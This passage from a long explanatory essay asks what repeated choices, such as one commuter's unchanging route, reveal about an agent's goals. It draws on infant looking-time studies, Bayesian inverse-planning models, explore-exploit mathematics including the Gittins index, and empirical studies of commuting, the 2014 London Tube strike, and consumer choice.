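If her dinners need a separate excuse, as improbable as the anxiety and unrelated to it, the probability that both are true is 1%. The ratio could then reach 100, which would lower the friend's confidence in Ana's stated aim from 80% to about 4%. His confidence would fall less if one excuse covered both the street and the dinners, or if he already had reason to believe the excuse, for example because Ana has told him about panic attacks.

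A vague excuse explains a repeated choice less well than it seems to. Ana might say that she isn't paying attention, so any street is as likely as another. That fits one left turn quite well, but if it were true, the probability of ten in a row would be about one in a million. The anxiety excuse is more definite, and the friend can check it by seeing whether she wanders at weekends.

### Infants and repeated reaches

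Infants seem to draw conclusions from repeated choices before they can talk. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes the standard procedure, which the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998. An infant watches a hand repeatedly reach for and grasp the same one of two toys until the infant's looking time drops to a set level. The experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. In some trials the hand reaches for the same toy in its new place, and in others it reaches to the old place and grasps the other toy.

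Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, although the arm made its usual movement. Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of this pattern. Nine-month-olds didn't show it when an inanimate object about the size of the arm touched the toy instead. Researchers usually conclude that infants expect a person to keep pursuing the same object. The measure is in some doubt, since *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports a dissociation between how long infants look at an action and where they look in anticipation of it.

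The experiment is informative because of the swap. Before it, "she wants the ball" and "she reaches to the left" predict the same movements, so further repetition can't show which is right. Ana's commute has never had a swap, so her friend can't tell whether she likes the street, the bakery on it or turning left. He would learn more by seeing whether she changed her route if the bakery moved.

Alternatives matter to infants as well. According to *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, infants who see a hand repeatedly grasp a toy with no other toy present typically don't look longer when the hand later chooses a different one. Extra effort by the agent may make up for the missing alternative. In an experiment described in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, an agent repeatedly detours around a wall to reach the only object present. The researchers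 expected infants to treat that object as the goal, but not when the agent took the same curved path with no wall in the way.

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned Woodward's procedure into a test for machines. In eight short clips, a simple shape moves to the same one of two objects, which stay in roughly the same places. The objects then trade places, and a model passes if its prediction error is higher when the shape goes to the other object in the old place than when it goes to the original object in the new place. Guessing would score 50%. Three neural networks scored 26.3%, 47.6% and 48.3%, although their training included episodes in which agents consistently approached a preferred object. The lowest-scoring model had learned to expect the shape to go to the same place, and the other two mostly predicted that it would go to whichever object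 was nearer. These were small models from 2021 and their scores are no guide to current systems, but they show that an observer can watch an agent repeatedly approach the same object and learn the wrong thing from it.

Gandhi and colleagues also report that infants form no expectations about an agent that has moved inefficiently from the start. In the terms used above, such an agent has a low β, so its choices reveal little about its goal.

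### Inverse planning

Adults' judgements about an agent's goal can come very close to Bayes' rule, at least in simple mazes. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) use a planning model with the softmax rule to calculate the probability of each movement for an agent with a given goal. They then use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the movements.

In one experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of an "alien" moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the alien's way, which was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others.

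When the alien walked around a solid wall, viewers rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal, because the path was the shortest way to either. When it walked around a wall with a gap, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. This is a simple case of the argument from habit, because the alien passed up an easy way to reach B.

In a second experiment, another 16 people watched each path to its end and judged what the alien had been aiming at earlier. Baker and colleagues correlated the ratings from both experiments with the predictions of four models. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

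| Model of the alien | Judging partway | Judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| One fixed goal, with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Heading for whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The fixed-goal model could account for a detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a low β. The changing-goal model could also account for a detour as a change of mind, and it has a parameter for the probability of such a change after each step. In the first experiment, the best-fitting value of this parameter was 0.25, so viewers apparently accepted a change of mind when the path strongly suggested one but otherwise assumed that the alien still had the same goal.

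The crude rule in the last row does nearly as well as the best model, which weakens the case that people are inverting a plan. Baker and colleagues reply that the rule fails on trials where the latest step is ambiguous and only the earlier path favours one goal. The reply is fair, but it rests on a small part of the data. The correlations also measure agreement with other people, who could all be wrong in the same way.

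*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) extends the approach to building with blocks. Sixty participants watched an agent make a move and judged which of two final arrangements it intended. The model's answers correlated with the participants' at 0.88 across these judgements and a related task about the agent's actions.

### A walker who gives in to doughnuts

Softmax treats mistakes as random. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses softmax to infer goals from descriptions in words, but notes that the rule covers only non-systematic departures from the best choice. If Ana departs from her aim in the same direction every morning, a friend who relies on softmax will mistake her weakness for a preference.

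*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a model that infers an agent's biases and false beliefs together with its preferences. The main bias it covers is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward *d* days away is divided by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

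In one example, walkers cross a small grid to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a slightly nearer branch of the same chain. She more likely wanted the café and didn't foresee how tempting the doughnut shop would be up close. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

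The model covers many possible walkers, who differ in how much they like each place, what they believe is open, how steeply they discount future rewards, whether they foresee their own temptation and how noisy their choices are. It calculates the probability of each walker given the path. In one test, a walker ended up at the doughnut chain on two of three trips and took the long way round to the café on the other. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without the bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

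Of fifty people who saw the same three trips, 54% chose the café. In a sample this small, that is compatible with an even split, so it's weak evidence that people's judgments match the model's. It does suggest that people don't simply count visits.

People explain a walker's path differently depending on what they already know about the walker. In another experiment, 120 people who had first seen two trips suggesting a liking for the café rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the best explanation of Alice's or Beth's path. In a further experiment, people without that background wrote their own explanations and more often suggested that the walker didn't know what was open or simply preferred one doughnut shop to the other. By the same logic, Ana's plea of weak will is more convincing to someone who has seen her seek out novelty elsewhere than to someone who knows only her commute and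 has to accept the plea as one more improbable assumption.

Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard, and they call finding alternatives a priority. Adding biases also lets more combinations of aims and failings fit the same path. Determining whether any amount of behaviour could show which combination is correct is a harder problem.

### How accurate are machines at this?

Researchers can measure accuracy properly when they have assigned the agent's goal themselves. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests how often a system's best guess is the agent's actual goal. The best of its four models was right 14% of the time after a tenth of the path, 36% after half and 59% after nine-tenths, but its accuracy fell to 56% on complete paths. Results were about the same for agents that were new to the model.

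*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines inverse planning with a language model. The language model generates possible goals and beliefs and estimates how probable each action would be under them, and the system then applies Bayes' rule. The system starts with few mental states and adds others, such as a belief about where something is, only if the gain in certainty about its answer justifies the extra computing.

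On questions about people's goals, AutoToM was right 62% of the time on the MMToM-QA benchmark and 77% on MuMA-ToM. GPT-4o, the language model inside it, scored 32% and 57% when it answered the same questions directly. AutoToM averaged 81% across five benchmarks, which also cover questions about beliefs. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM's probability estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. Ana's friend would have the same trouble telling a love of novelty from a love of being thought adventurous.

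## When would an agent that values novelty still repeat itself?

An agent that values novelty would still repeat itself once it had found something so good that untried options were no longer worth trying. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski made a broader version of this point in a 2019 online reply to Gordon Worley, who had proposed that human values come from minimising prediction error, the gap between what the brain expects and what it senses. In *It’s Easy to Overestimate The Degree to which Agents Minimize Prediction Error*, Demski argued that almost any agent looks as if it seeks predictability once it has learned its environment, because it keeps doing what worked before. For example, Demski says he likes variety, but he often eats the same foods because he has found a set he particularly enjoys and rotates between them. An observer might wrongly conclude that he likes familiarity.

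### Worley's theory and Demski's objection

Worley describes the brain as a hierarchy of control systems that work like thermostats. Each one compares its input with a set point and sends a good signal when they match and a bad signal when they don't. On this theory, familiar things feel good because they are easy to predict. Worley likes the theory partly because it is simple and partly because it lets us look for values inside the brain, so we depend less on guessing them from behaviour.

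Demski also objected that evolution may have given people a taste for surprise, much as machine learning researchers have found it useful to reward agents for reaching unpredictable states because this makes them explore. Worley answered that surprise is bad in itself, but that some control systems expect a certain amount of it and send a good signal when it comes. When life gets too predictable, they send bad signals, which a person feels as restlessness. This explains, in his view, why people don't sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens, and he thought it mostly answered Demski's point about food too.

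Demski disagreed, and he seems to be right. Worley's answer shows how his theory could allow for curiosity, but it doesn't show that routine is evidence for the theory, because competent agents with quite different goals would also settle into routines. If someone who loves predictability and someone who loves variety would both eat the same few dinners after a year, those dinners have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they favour neither aim.

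"Almost any agent" is vague, though. How soon an agent settles into repeating itself depends on how much it values novelty, and a simple example shows how strong this effect is.

### The dinner problem

Exploration means trying uncertain options to learn about them, and exploitation means using the best option known so far. Suppose Ana knows a dish worth 7 to her. There is one other dish she has never tried, which could be worth anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. One taste will tell her its value. She has *n* dinners left before she moves away.

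If she tries the new dish tonight, she can expect a dinner worth 5, which is 2 less than usual. On each later night she can eat whichever dish turned out better. There is a 70% chance that this is the old dish, worth 7, and a 30% chance that it is the new one, which would then be worth 8.5 on average. A later dinner is therefore worth

0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 8.5 = 7.45,

or 0.45 more than before. Trying the dish pays when 0.45 × (*n* − 1) is greater than 2, which happens from *n* = 6.

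If the dish she knows is worth 9, she loses an average of 4 tonight by trying the new one. The new dish has only a 10% chance of being better, and then by 0.5 on average, so she gains an average of 0.05 on each later night. Trying it is worthwhile only if *n* is at least 82.

Now suppose that Ana also values novelty for its own sake, and gets a bonus of 1 the first time she eats any dish. For a known dish worth *k*, where *k* is at least 5, and a bonus of *b*, trying the new dish pays when

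(*n* − 1) × (10 − *k*)² ÷ 20 > *k* − 5 − *b*.

| Value of the known dish | Gain on each later dinner | Trying pays from, with no bonus | Trying pays from, with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.45 | *n* = 6 | *n* = 4 |
| 8 | 0.20 | *n* = 17 | *n* = 12 |
| 9 | 0.05 | *n* = 82 | *n* = 62 |

With a dish worth 9 and 50 dinners left, Ana should eat that dish every time, whether or not she gets the bonus. The only thing her friend would learn about her taste for novelty from watching her is that the bonus isn't much larger than 1.

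The thresholds stay the same if there are many untried dishes. Each new dish she tries leaves her with fewer dinners and a favourite at least as good as before, so once trying new dishes stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. Suppose she has a year of dinners ahead and the menu never runs out. Without the bonus, she would settle when she found a dish worth about 9.5, after trying about 19 new dishes on average. With the bonus, she would try about 21. Either way, she would repeat a dish at well over 300 dinners, and a friend who began watching in the spring would probably see no difference. Only a bonus of more than 5 would guarantee that she never settled.

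People may also stop trying new options too early. Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist, remarks in *Monkeys choose variety for variety's sake* (2010) that someone may every day eat a cereal she would rate 8, without having tried one on the same shelf that she would rate 9. He finds this puzzling, and the table suggests he is right to, because under the same assumptions anyone with 17 or more breakfasts left should try an unfamiliar cereal, even if she has no liking for novelty.

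Repetition also makes more sense when few dinners are left, and people do seem to choose the familiar as an ending approaches. According to officeinsight's *Research Design Connections*, researchers found that people did this partly because familiar things were more likely to be personally meaningful to them, not only because they were safe. The dinner problem doesn't account for personal meaning.

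### The Gittins index

The dinner problem is easy because one taste settles what a dish is worth. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent chooses repeatedly among several sources of uncertain reward and may learn only a little from each try. As *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) recounts, Gittins showed in 1979 that an agent that goes on for ever and discounts later rewards at a constant rate does best by calculating a number for each option, now called the Gittins index, and taking the option with the highest. An option's index depends only on what the agent currently knows about that option. In the general formula given in *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023), the index is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that any rule for when to stop trying the option can achieve.

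Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the idea more intuitively, as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. For Ana's untried dish, the index is the value *G* of a known dish that would leave her indifferent about trying the new one. Suppose she has no moving date but cares about each dinner δ times as much as the one before. Without a novelty bonus,

*G* − 5 = δ ÷ (1 − δ) × (10 − *G*)² ÷ 20.

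The left side is what she loses tonight by trying the dish, and the right side is the discounted gain on all later nights. If δ is 0.9, *G* is about 7.6, so she would give up a dish worth 7 to try the new one but not a dish worth 9. If δ is 0.99, *G* is about 9.1 and she would give up either. Ana could therefore behave quite differently depending on how patient she is, even if she likes novelty just as much.

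The best order for exploring can also mislead an observer. In an example from Scully and Terenin, an agent already has a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes, but it can keep only one prize. Box A holds 14 half the time and otherwise nothing, while box B holds 18 a fifth of the time and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one box, A would be better, with an expected result of 11 against 10.6 for B. Since it can open both, it should start with B and open A only if B is empty, which gives an expected result of 11.4, against 11.3 for starting with A. The indices, 13 for B and 12 for A, give the right order. An observer who judged each box as if the agent could open only that one might think the agent preferred long shots.

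### Settling on the worse option

An agent can follow the best policy and still repeat an inferior choice forever. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that this seller often faces the same problem as a gambler with two slot machines. Each customer gives the seller only weak evidence about which price earns more. After enough bad luck with the better price, the best policy is to abandon it, and the seller then gets no further evidence that could correct the mistake.

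The same can happen with restaurants. Suppose Ana knows a café that cooks a good dinner 60% of the time, and a new place opens for which she considers every success rate equally likely. A good dinner is worth 1 to her and a bad one 0, and δ is 0.9. Her best policy is to try the new place and, if the first dinner is bad, return to the café for good. If the new place cooks a good dinner 80% of the time, she has a 20% chance of abandoning it after the first night. She might then eat at the café for ten years even though the new place is better, and a friend watching her couldn't conclude that she dislikes new restaurants.

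The result depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists it as a myth that the Gittins rule always leads to incomplete learning, since Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version leads to complete learning. Ana's defence also explains only why she doesn't go back to restaurants she has tried, so it doesn't account for the ones she has never been to.

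### Not knowing one's own tastes

Ana may never try something because she wrongly expects to dislike it. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) say that one of them thought celeriac sounded unpleasant until she tasted it and liked it. In their theory, a shopper learns how much she likes a good only by consuming a reasonable amount of it. She has to give up something else to do this, so she never tries some goods she would enjoy. Her choices eventually become stable, but this may be because she has stopped learning. Her remaining mistakes tend to be underestimates, because she buys the goods she overrates and finds out, but may never buy the ones she underrates.

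Delaney and colleagues tested this online with 646 people, who spent a budget over 10 or 20 rounds on bread and ten fictitious fruits. Bread was always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80, but participants saw only a rough guess of it until they had bought one. Only 16% of those with 10 rounds tried everything, compared with 50% of those with 20. At the end, about a third of each group had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that was better, which they had no reason to try given what they knew.

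In 21% of choices, participants mistakenly picked a good they had already tried over another they knew to be worth more, so carelessness may explain some of their failure to find the best fruit. The theory accounts for Ana's dinners better than for her general claim about novelty. She could easily be wrong about celeriac, but by now she has probably had enough new experiences to know whether she enjoys them.

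### Novelty, surprise and information

Ana may say "novelty" when she means surprise or information. Something is novel if she has seldom or never met it before, surprising if she didn't expect it, and informative if it changes what she believes. If she wants surprise, she might walk the same route for years because it passes a street market with different stalls every day. If she wants information, she might sit at the same library desk every evening with a different book. Demski suggested in the 2019 discussion that people enjoy making progress in understanding things. They like orderly things while they are still learning from them, then get bored and need something else.

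Experiments can distinguish seeking novelty from seeking surprise or information. Modirshanechi (2023) compared 21 people with simulated agents that sought only novelty, only surprise or only information, 500 of each. The people behaved most like the novelty-seekers, and both kept returning to a part of the task with random outcomes. The sample is small, but it shows how a novelty-seeker might repeat an action many times because its results keep changing. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* reports that novelty influenced the choices of children aged 4 to 6 in experiments even when there was no uncertainty to resolve.

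People can also prefer a familiar thing to a new one when they still have something to learn about it. *Novelty preferences depend on goals* (Sehl, Tran and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which children of the same age saw a toy demonstrated in a way that left it unclear how it worked, and then preferred playing with that toy to playing with a new one. According to *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people approach uncertainty up to a point but avoid it when it is particularly high. If Ana has just started a difficult job, she may already have as much uncertainty as she wants and choose a familiar dinner.

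### Learning about a strange chair, and owning one

Sehl and colleagues compared what people want to learn about with what they want to have. They showed 498 children and 659 adults pairs of pictures of everyday objects, one familiar and one strange, such as a chair with four legs and a chair with ten. Some participants chose which object they would rather have, and others chose which they would rather learn about or try using.

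In the second of the four experiments, 253 adults mostly wanted to learn about the strange objects but to have the familiar ones. The 242 children, aged 4 to 7, showed the same pattern, and their two preferences already differed by about age four and a quarter. Because the strange objects also looked more complicated, the last experiment used new pairs in which the researchers tried to make the strange objects at least as simple as the familiar ones. Another 194 adults still showed the same pattern. *Children's Novelty Preferences Depend on Information-Seeking Goals*, an earlier conference paper, reported a similar result with people, in which children wanted to learn about foreign characters more than local ones but liked both equally.

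Sehl and colleagues suggest that having an object involves more commitment and risk than learning about it. That would explain why someone who loves novelty might furnish her flat with ordinary chairs. It explains less well which object people said they would like to try using, since trying an object involves little commitment. Children had no clear preference, and adults still mostly chose the familiar object, though less often than when choosing one to have. The Psychonomic Society's *Commitment issues* suggests that people may have been curious about things they wouldn't learn by using the object, such as who made it.

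The experiments show that the same kind of person can look curious or conservative depending on the question. The participants only answered questions about pictures, so the experiments don't show what they would pay for a ten-legged chair. Ana's choice of street is much more like choosing something to try than something to have, because an unfamiliar street commits her to only one walk.

### Routine in one place, variety in another

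Ana might keep her commute and dinners the same to save time for novelty elsewhere. If an unfamiliar route took four minutes longer, using it on 240 working days would take an extra 16 hours a year, enough for a day out in a city she has never seen. But her four routes are about the same length, so she can save only attention. Her friend can check this explanation by looking for new things elsewhere in Ana's life, where the saved time or attention should show up.

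Some evidence suggests that novelty in one part of life goes with more novelty in another. Petzke and Schomaker (2022), in *A bias toward the unknown*, had 18 volunteers choose repeatedly between pairs of foods. In a fifth of the choices, one option was a closed box containing an unknown food. The volunteers chose the box more often in an unfamiliar room than in a familiar one. In a second experiment, held online during the COVID-19 pandemic, people who scored high on novelty-seeking chose the unknown more often than low scorers, while those who moved around within a smaller area chose it less often. The first experiment ended early because of a lockdown, and the second can't establish cause. Still, if the pattern is general, a monotonous commute would make Ana slightly less likely to try something new at dinner.

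An agent that values novelty sometimes repeats a choice because that choice gives it variety. In *How to spend a token*, Addessi, Mancini and colleagues (2010) taught eight capuchin monkeys to exchange tokens for food. One token bought a piece of the monkey's favourite food. The other, the variety token, bought one piece of any food on a tray of ten, which held the favourite and nine foods the monkey liked less. Each monkey made 400 choices between the tokens, and on average they chose the variety token 74% of the time. When they used it, all eight usually took one of the less preferred foods.

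This is good evidence of a taste for variety because the monkeys gave up food they valued more to get it. In earlier tests, each had treated one piece of its favourite as worth between two and three pieces of these other foods, so choosing one piece of another food meant giving up at least half the value. When the researchers replaced the nine foods with ones the monkeys liked even less, seven monkeys still chose the variety token 65% of the time, but only three clearly preferred the less-liked foods to the favourite.

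Tiring of particular foods could explain some of the monkeys' apparent variety-seeking, but Addessi and colleagues found signs of it in only about 17% of sessions, and all the food in the experiment came to 3 or 4% of their normal energy intake. After the first round of tests, only three of the eight monkeys still ranked their original favourite first, so some of the apparent variety-seeking may have been monkeys choosing a new favourite.

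A monkey called Robot preferred the variety token in both rounds, so he picked the same token hundreds of times. An observer who saw only the tokens would have said he was choosing out of habit. Ana's street could be similar if it leads to the market where she finds something new every morning. Her friend would have to follow her to the end of the street to find out.

### When repetition still counts against the aim

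Each of these defences applies only if novelty takes money or effort, trying something new is risky, the agent has little time ahead, or it has a source of novelty that the friend hasn't seen. When none of these conditions holds, so that novelty takes no money or effort, is informative and will be available for years, repetition is evidence against the aim.

The friend first needs to know whether Ana tried the other three streets before he started watching. If she walked each of them in her first week, none is completely new any more, though some novelty returns as shops change and trees flower. The reward function suggested earlier gives her a point for walking any street she hasn't walked in the past month, so four streets can supply only about four points a month. In a month with 20 working days, even a devoted novelty-seeker would score nothing on about 16 of them. How often Ana repeats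 herself is therefore very weak evidence about whether she values novelty.

We can learn more from what she never does. She would lose almost nothing by walking each of the other three streets once a month, yet over a year she has passed up about 36 of these chances. In the dinner problem, this is like having an untried dish that she expects to be exactly as good as her usual one. Even someone with no taste for novelty should try it if she has another dinner to come, because she could order it again if it turns out to be better. Someone who values novelty even slightly should try it on her last night too.

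If Ana still never takes a different street to work after several years, either she likes familiarity more than novelty, at least on her commute, or she isn't really choosing her route.

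## Do people's habits show what they want?

People's habits are a loose guide to what they want, because people often keep routines that serve even their simplest aims badly. Commuters who want a quick journey can take a slower route for years without realising it. Some people keep repeating an action after they stop wanting its result. Ana's friend therefore needs to know how people with different aims behave before he can say what a year of left turns means.

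### How repetitive people are

Song et al. (2010) used phone records to find out how well anyone could predict where a person will be in a given hour. Over three months, they followed 50,000 people who used their phones often and visited more than two places. The records gave the nearest phone mast for each call, which located the caller within an area of about 3 square kilometres.

They used these records to calculate each person's entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain her location is. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the typical person had moved at random among her usual places, her entropy would have been about 6 bits, the same as choosing at random among 64 places. When they took into account how often and in what order people visited places, the typical entropy was only 0.8 bits, the same as choosing at random among 1.74 places.

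Entropy limits how good a prediction can be. If *S* is a person's entropy, *N* is the number of places she visits and Π is the largest share of hours that any method could predict correctly, then

*S* = *H*(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(*N* − 1),

where *H*(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a given prediction is right. With *N* = 64 and Π = 0.93, the two terms are about 0.37 and 0.42, which add up to roughly 0.8. This is where Song et al.'s best-known result comes from, that a perfect method could predict a typical person's location 93% of the time.

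That figure is an upper limit on how accurately people's locations can be predicted, not a measure of how often they repeat themselves. People were at their usual place for that hour of the week about 70% of the time. This rose to about 90% at night and was lowest around lunchtime and in the early evening. Being at home at 3 a.m. is very weak evidence of whether someone likes novelty. People who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were about as predictable as those who stayed within ten, so even extensive travel can follow a routine.

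Later work on location data gives reasons to be cautious about the 93% figure. *From A to B* (2016), which analyses GPS traces from 604 people, notes that predictability limits above 90% come from studies that predict where someone will be in the next time slot. Many of these predictions are easy, because a person who is at her desk at ten is usually still there at eleven. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* finds, from precise location data on more than 400 people, that visits to new places and to places people go only once are among the main reasons their movements are hard to predict.

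Phone masts are too far apart to show which street someone took. In *Understanding individual routing behaviour*, Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues (2016) used GPS records of 92,419 journeys made by 526 private cars in four European cities over 18 months. They grouped journeys by the same driver between the same two places and counted the different routes. Most drivers used only a few routes for a routine trip, and about a third used only one. Drivers who used several tended to have a clear favourite, especially once they had made the trip more than 20 times.

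These favourites often weren't the quickest routes. In about 53% of cases, the driver's favourite differed from the top suggestion of a popular online routing service, and for about 34% of routine trips, none of the driver's routes matched any of the service's suggestions. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that the service could be wrong about the best route. A driver may also be dropping off a passenger or avoiding an unpleasant area, so a slow route can serve an aim that the GPS record doesn't show.

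In *A revealed preference study on route choices in a congested network*, Ramos, Frejinger and colleagues (2012) found that travellers were willing to stick to their preferred routes even after long delays, and attributed this to habit. A driver might also reasonably think that one bad morning is little evidence of how the next will go.

These studies show that having one regular route is common, so the friend should be wary of any explanation of Ana's commute that requires her to be unusual. None of them compares people who love novelty with people who don't, so he can't get his likelihood ratio from them.

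### The London Underground strike

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems used the strike in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2015) to test whether commuters had already found their best route. If they had, those forced to try another route should have gone back to their old one as soon as the stations reopened.

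Larcom and colleagues had records from electronic travel cards for four weeks around the strike. They selected 18,113 people who travelled between 7 and 10 a.m. on all 18 ordinary working days and on at least one strike day. They defined a person's usual journey as the one between the stations where she had most often entered and left the network before the strike. They compared how much behaviour changed after the strike among people it had disrupted and people it hadn't. The comparison removes any change common to both groups, such as a seasonal effect.

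The researchers couldn't see where people changed trains, so they couldn't be sure whom the strike had disrupted, and they tried several definitions of a disrupted commuter. The last column of this table covers only the 6,946 people who made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. It gives the extra share of disrupted commuters who were travelling differently on the last working day in the data.

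| Who counts as disrupted | Extra fall in the chance of making the usual journey | Extra switchers among people with a strict routine |
|---|---|---|
| People who left their usual journey during the strike | 5.7 points | 5.4 points |
| People whose usual entry or exit station closed | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| People whose journey time changed by at least 20% | 2.1 points | 1.2 points |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the definition in the first row. The second misses people who change trains at a closed station, and the third can include someone whose usual train was just late. Under the first, the undisrupted group hardly changed its behaviour after the strike, as one would expect if the definition had sorted people correctly.

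But the first definition also has a weakness, because it includes people who left their usual journey for reasons unrelated to the strike. Someone about to move to another office might have travelled differently during and after the strike anyway. People couldn't choose whether their station closed, so this objection applies less to the second row, where the estimates are smaller. The researchers' short article *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015) reports that about one in 20 commuters kept their new route. That figure is closer to the upper end of their estimates than to the middle.

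The people who switched might just have replaced one habit with another. Larcom and colleagues reply that habits take much longer than two days to form, and that many commuters went on experimenting before they settled. One commuter, who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf, started from Elverson Road during the strike, then alternated between Sydenham and Elverson Road for a while before settling on Elverson Road.

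Disrupted commuters cut their average journey of about 32 minutes by around 1%, or 20 seconds, compared with undisrupted commuters. This average includes everyone who went back to their old route. If one commuter in 20 accounted for the whole saving, each of them would have saved nearly seven minutes per journey. Some people may have switched for other reasons, such as a quieter train or a more pleasant walk at the end.

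Poor information seems to be part of why commuters had not found these routes earlier. The Underground map shows how stations connect but distorts the distances between them. People who lived or worked where the map was more distorted were generally more likely to change their journey after the disruption. Among commuters who used only one line, those on slower lines also seemed more likely to change, though this result is less certain because the sample was smaller.

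Commuters might still have had a good reason not to look for a better route, if looking was unpleasant enough. Larcom and colleagues estimated how unpleasant it would have to be. They assumed that a saving of 40 seconds a day would last four years, and valued it at about £380 using an earlier estimate of how much people dislike commuting. On their reasoning, a commuter who was searching optimally would have refused to try the most promising new route for one day unless somebody paid her more than that. They find this implausible and conclude that people experiment too little.

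The calculation assumes that saving 40 seconds is worth one sixty-sixth as much as saving 44 minutes, the earlier estimate. It may be worth much less, since hardly anyone would notice arriving 20 seconds sooner. The published version, *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017), makes the slightly weaker claim that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

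For the argument from habit, the size of the loss matters less than the fact that a commuter can keep strictly to a route she wouldn't choose if she knew the alternatives. Nearly all commuters want a quick journey, other things being equal. If a repeated route can fail to serve even that aim, it is weak evidence about whether Ana lives for novelty, which has much less to do with commuting. The friend's earlier calculation treated wanting a short trip as the rival explanation for her usual street, but the strike suggests that someone who wants a short trip may also be on the wrong street.

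Most disrupted commuters went back to their old journey after the strike. Their routine was then better evidence of a preference than it had been before, because they had tried something else and turned it down. If roadworks closed Ana's street for two days and she returned to it on the third, her friend would know that she had recently seen at least one alternative.

### What people order and buy

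People who order food online explore fairly sensibly. Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*, analysed about 1.6 million orders by 195,333 customers of a delivery service. The data seem to be the same as those in *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, which cover two months in 2018 and 30,552 restaurants in 197 cities. With only about eight orders per customer, the data can show how people try restaurants but not how a person's dinner choices become regular over a year.

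Schulz and colleagues found that customers were drawn to restaurants they were uncertain about, which is what we would expect if they wanted to learn which ones were good. Customers also adjusted how much they explored to the average quality of restaurants in their city, and a good or bad meal affected their willingness to try similar places. If Ana has had three disappointing meals at noodle bars, she may never try a fourth, but that doesn't show she is indifferent to new restaurants.

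In supermarkets, by contrast, more than 280,000 shoppers tracked over several years became less likely to try an alternative the longer they had been buying the same product. They also preferred coupons for other products when they had only recently started buying their current one. If products change over time, a shopper who keeps buying one becomes less certain about the rest, so a shopper who wants to find the best one should instead grow more willing to try others.

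Part of a pattern like this can appear even if nobody changes. Suppose half of all shoppers switch products on 50% of trips and the other half on 10%, so that together they switch on 30% of trips. Among those who have just gone five trips without switching, 95% belong to the second group, and the chance of a switch on the next trip is only about 12%. The chance is lower because most of these shoppers rarely switched to begin with, not because any of them has become more attached to the product.

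*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* proposes a psychological model in which each choice shifts a person's preferences towards the item she chose and away from those she rejected, making the same choice more likely next time. In a simple simulation, this process produced strong preferences without any feedback about which option was better. In an experiment, people also came to put more weight on the attributes that had favoured their earlier choice.

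Suppose Ana first chose a mild curry over a hot one because the waiter recommended it. If the model is right, after a year of mild curries she might care a lot about mildness, even though this preference didn't guide her first choice. Habit models of tobacco purchases raise the same difficulty.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists test whether an action is a habit by making its outcome worthless and seeing whether the action continues. The procedure is called outcome devaluation, and its standard form uses rats:

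1. Train a rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, make the pellets unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat some and then giving it a drug that makes it ill.
3. Put the rat back with the lever, deliver no pellets, and count how often it presses.

The experimenter withholds the pellets in the last stage because the rat could otherwise learn that pressing now brings food it dislikes. It would then stop pressing even if the action had been a habit. Without pellets, the rat can press less only if it connects the lever with food it now dislikes.

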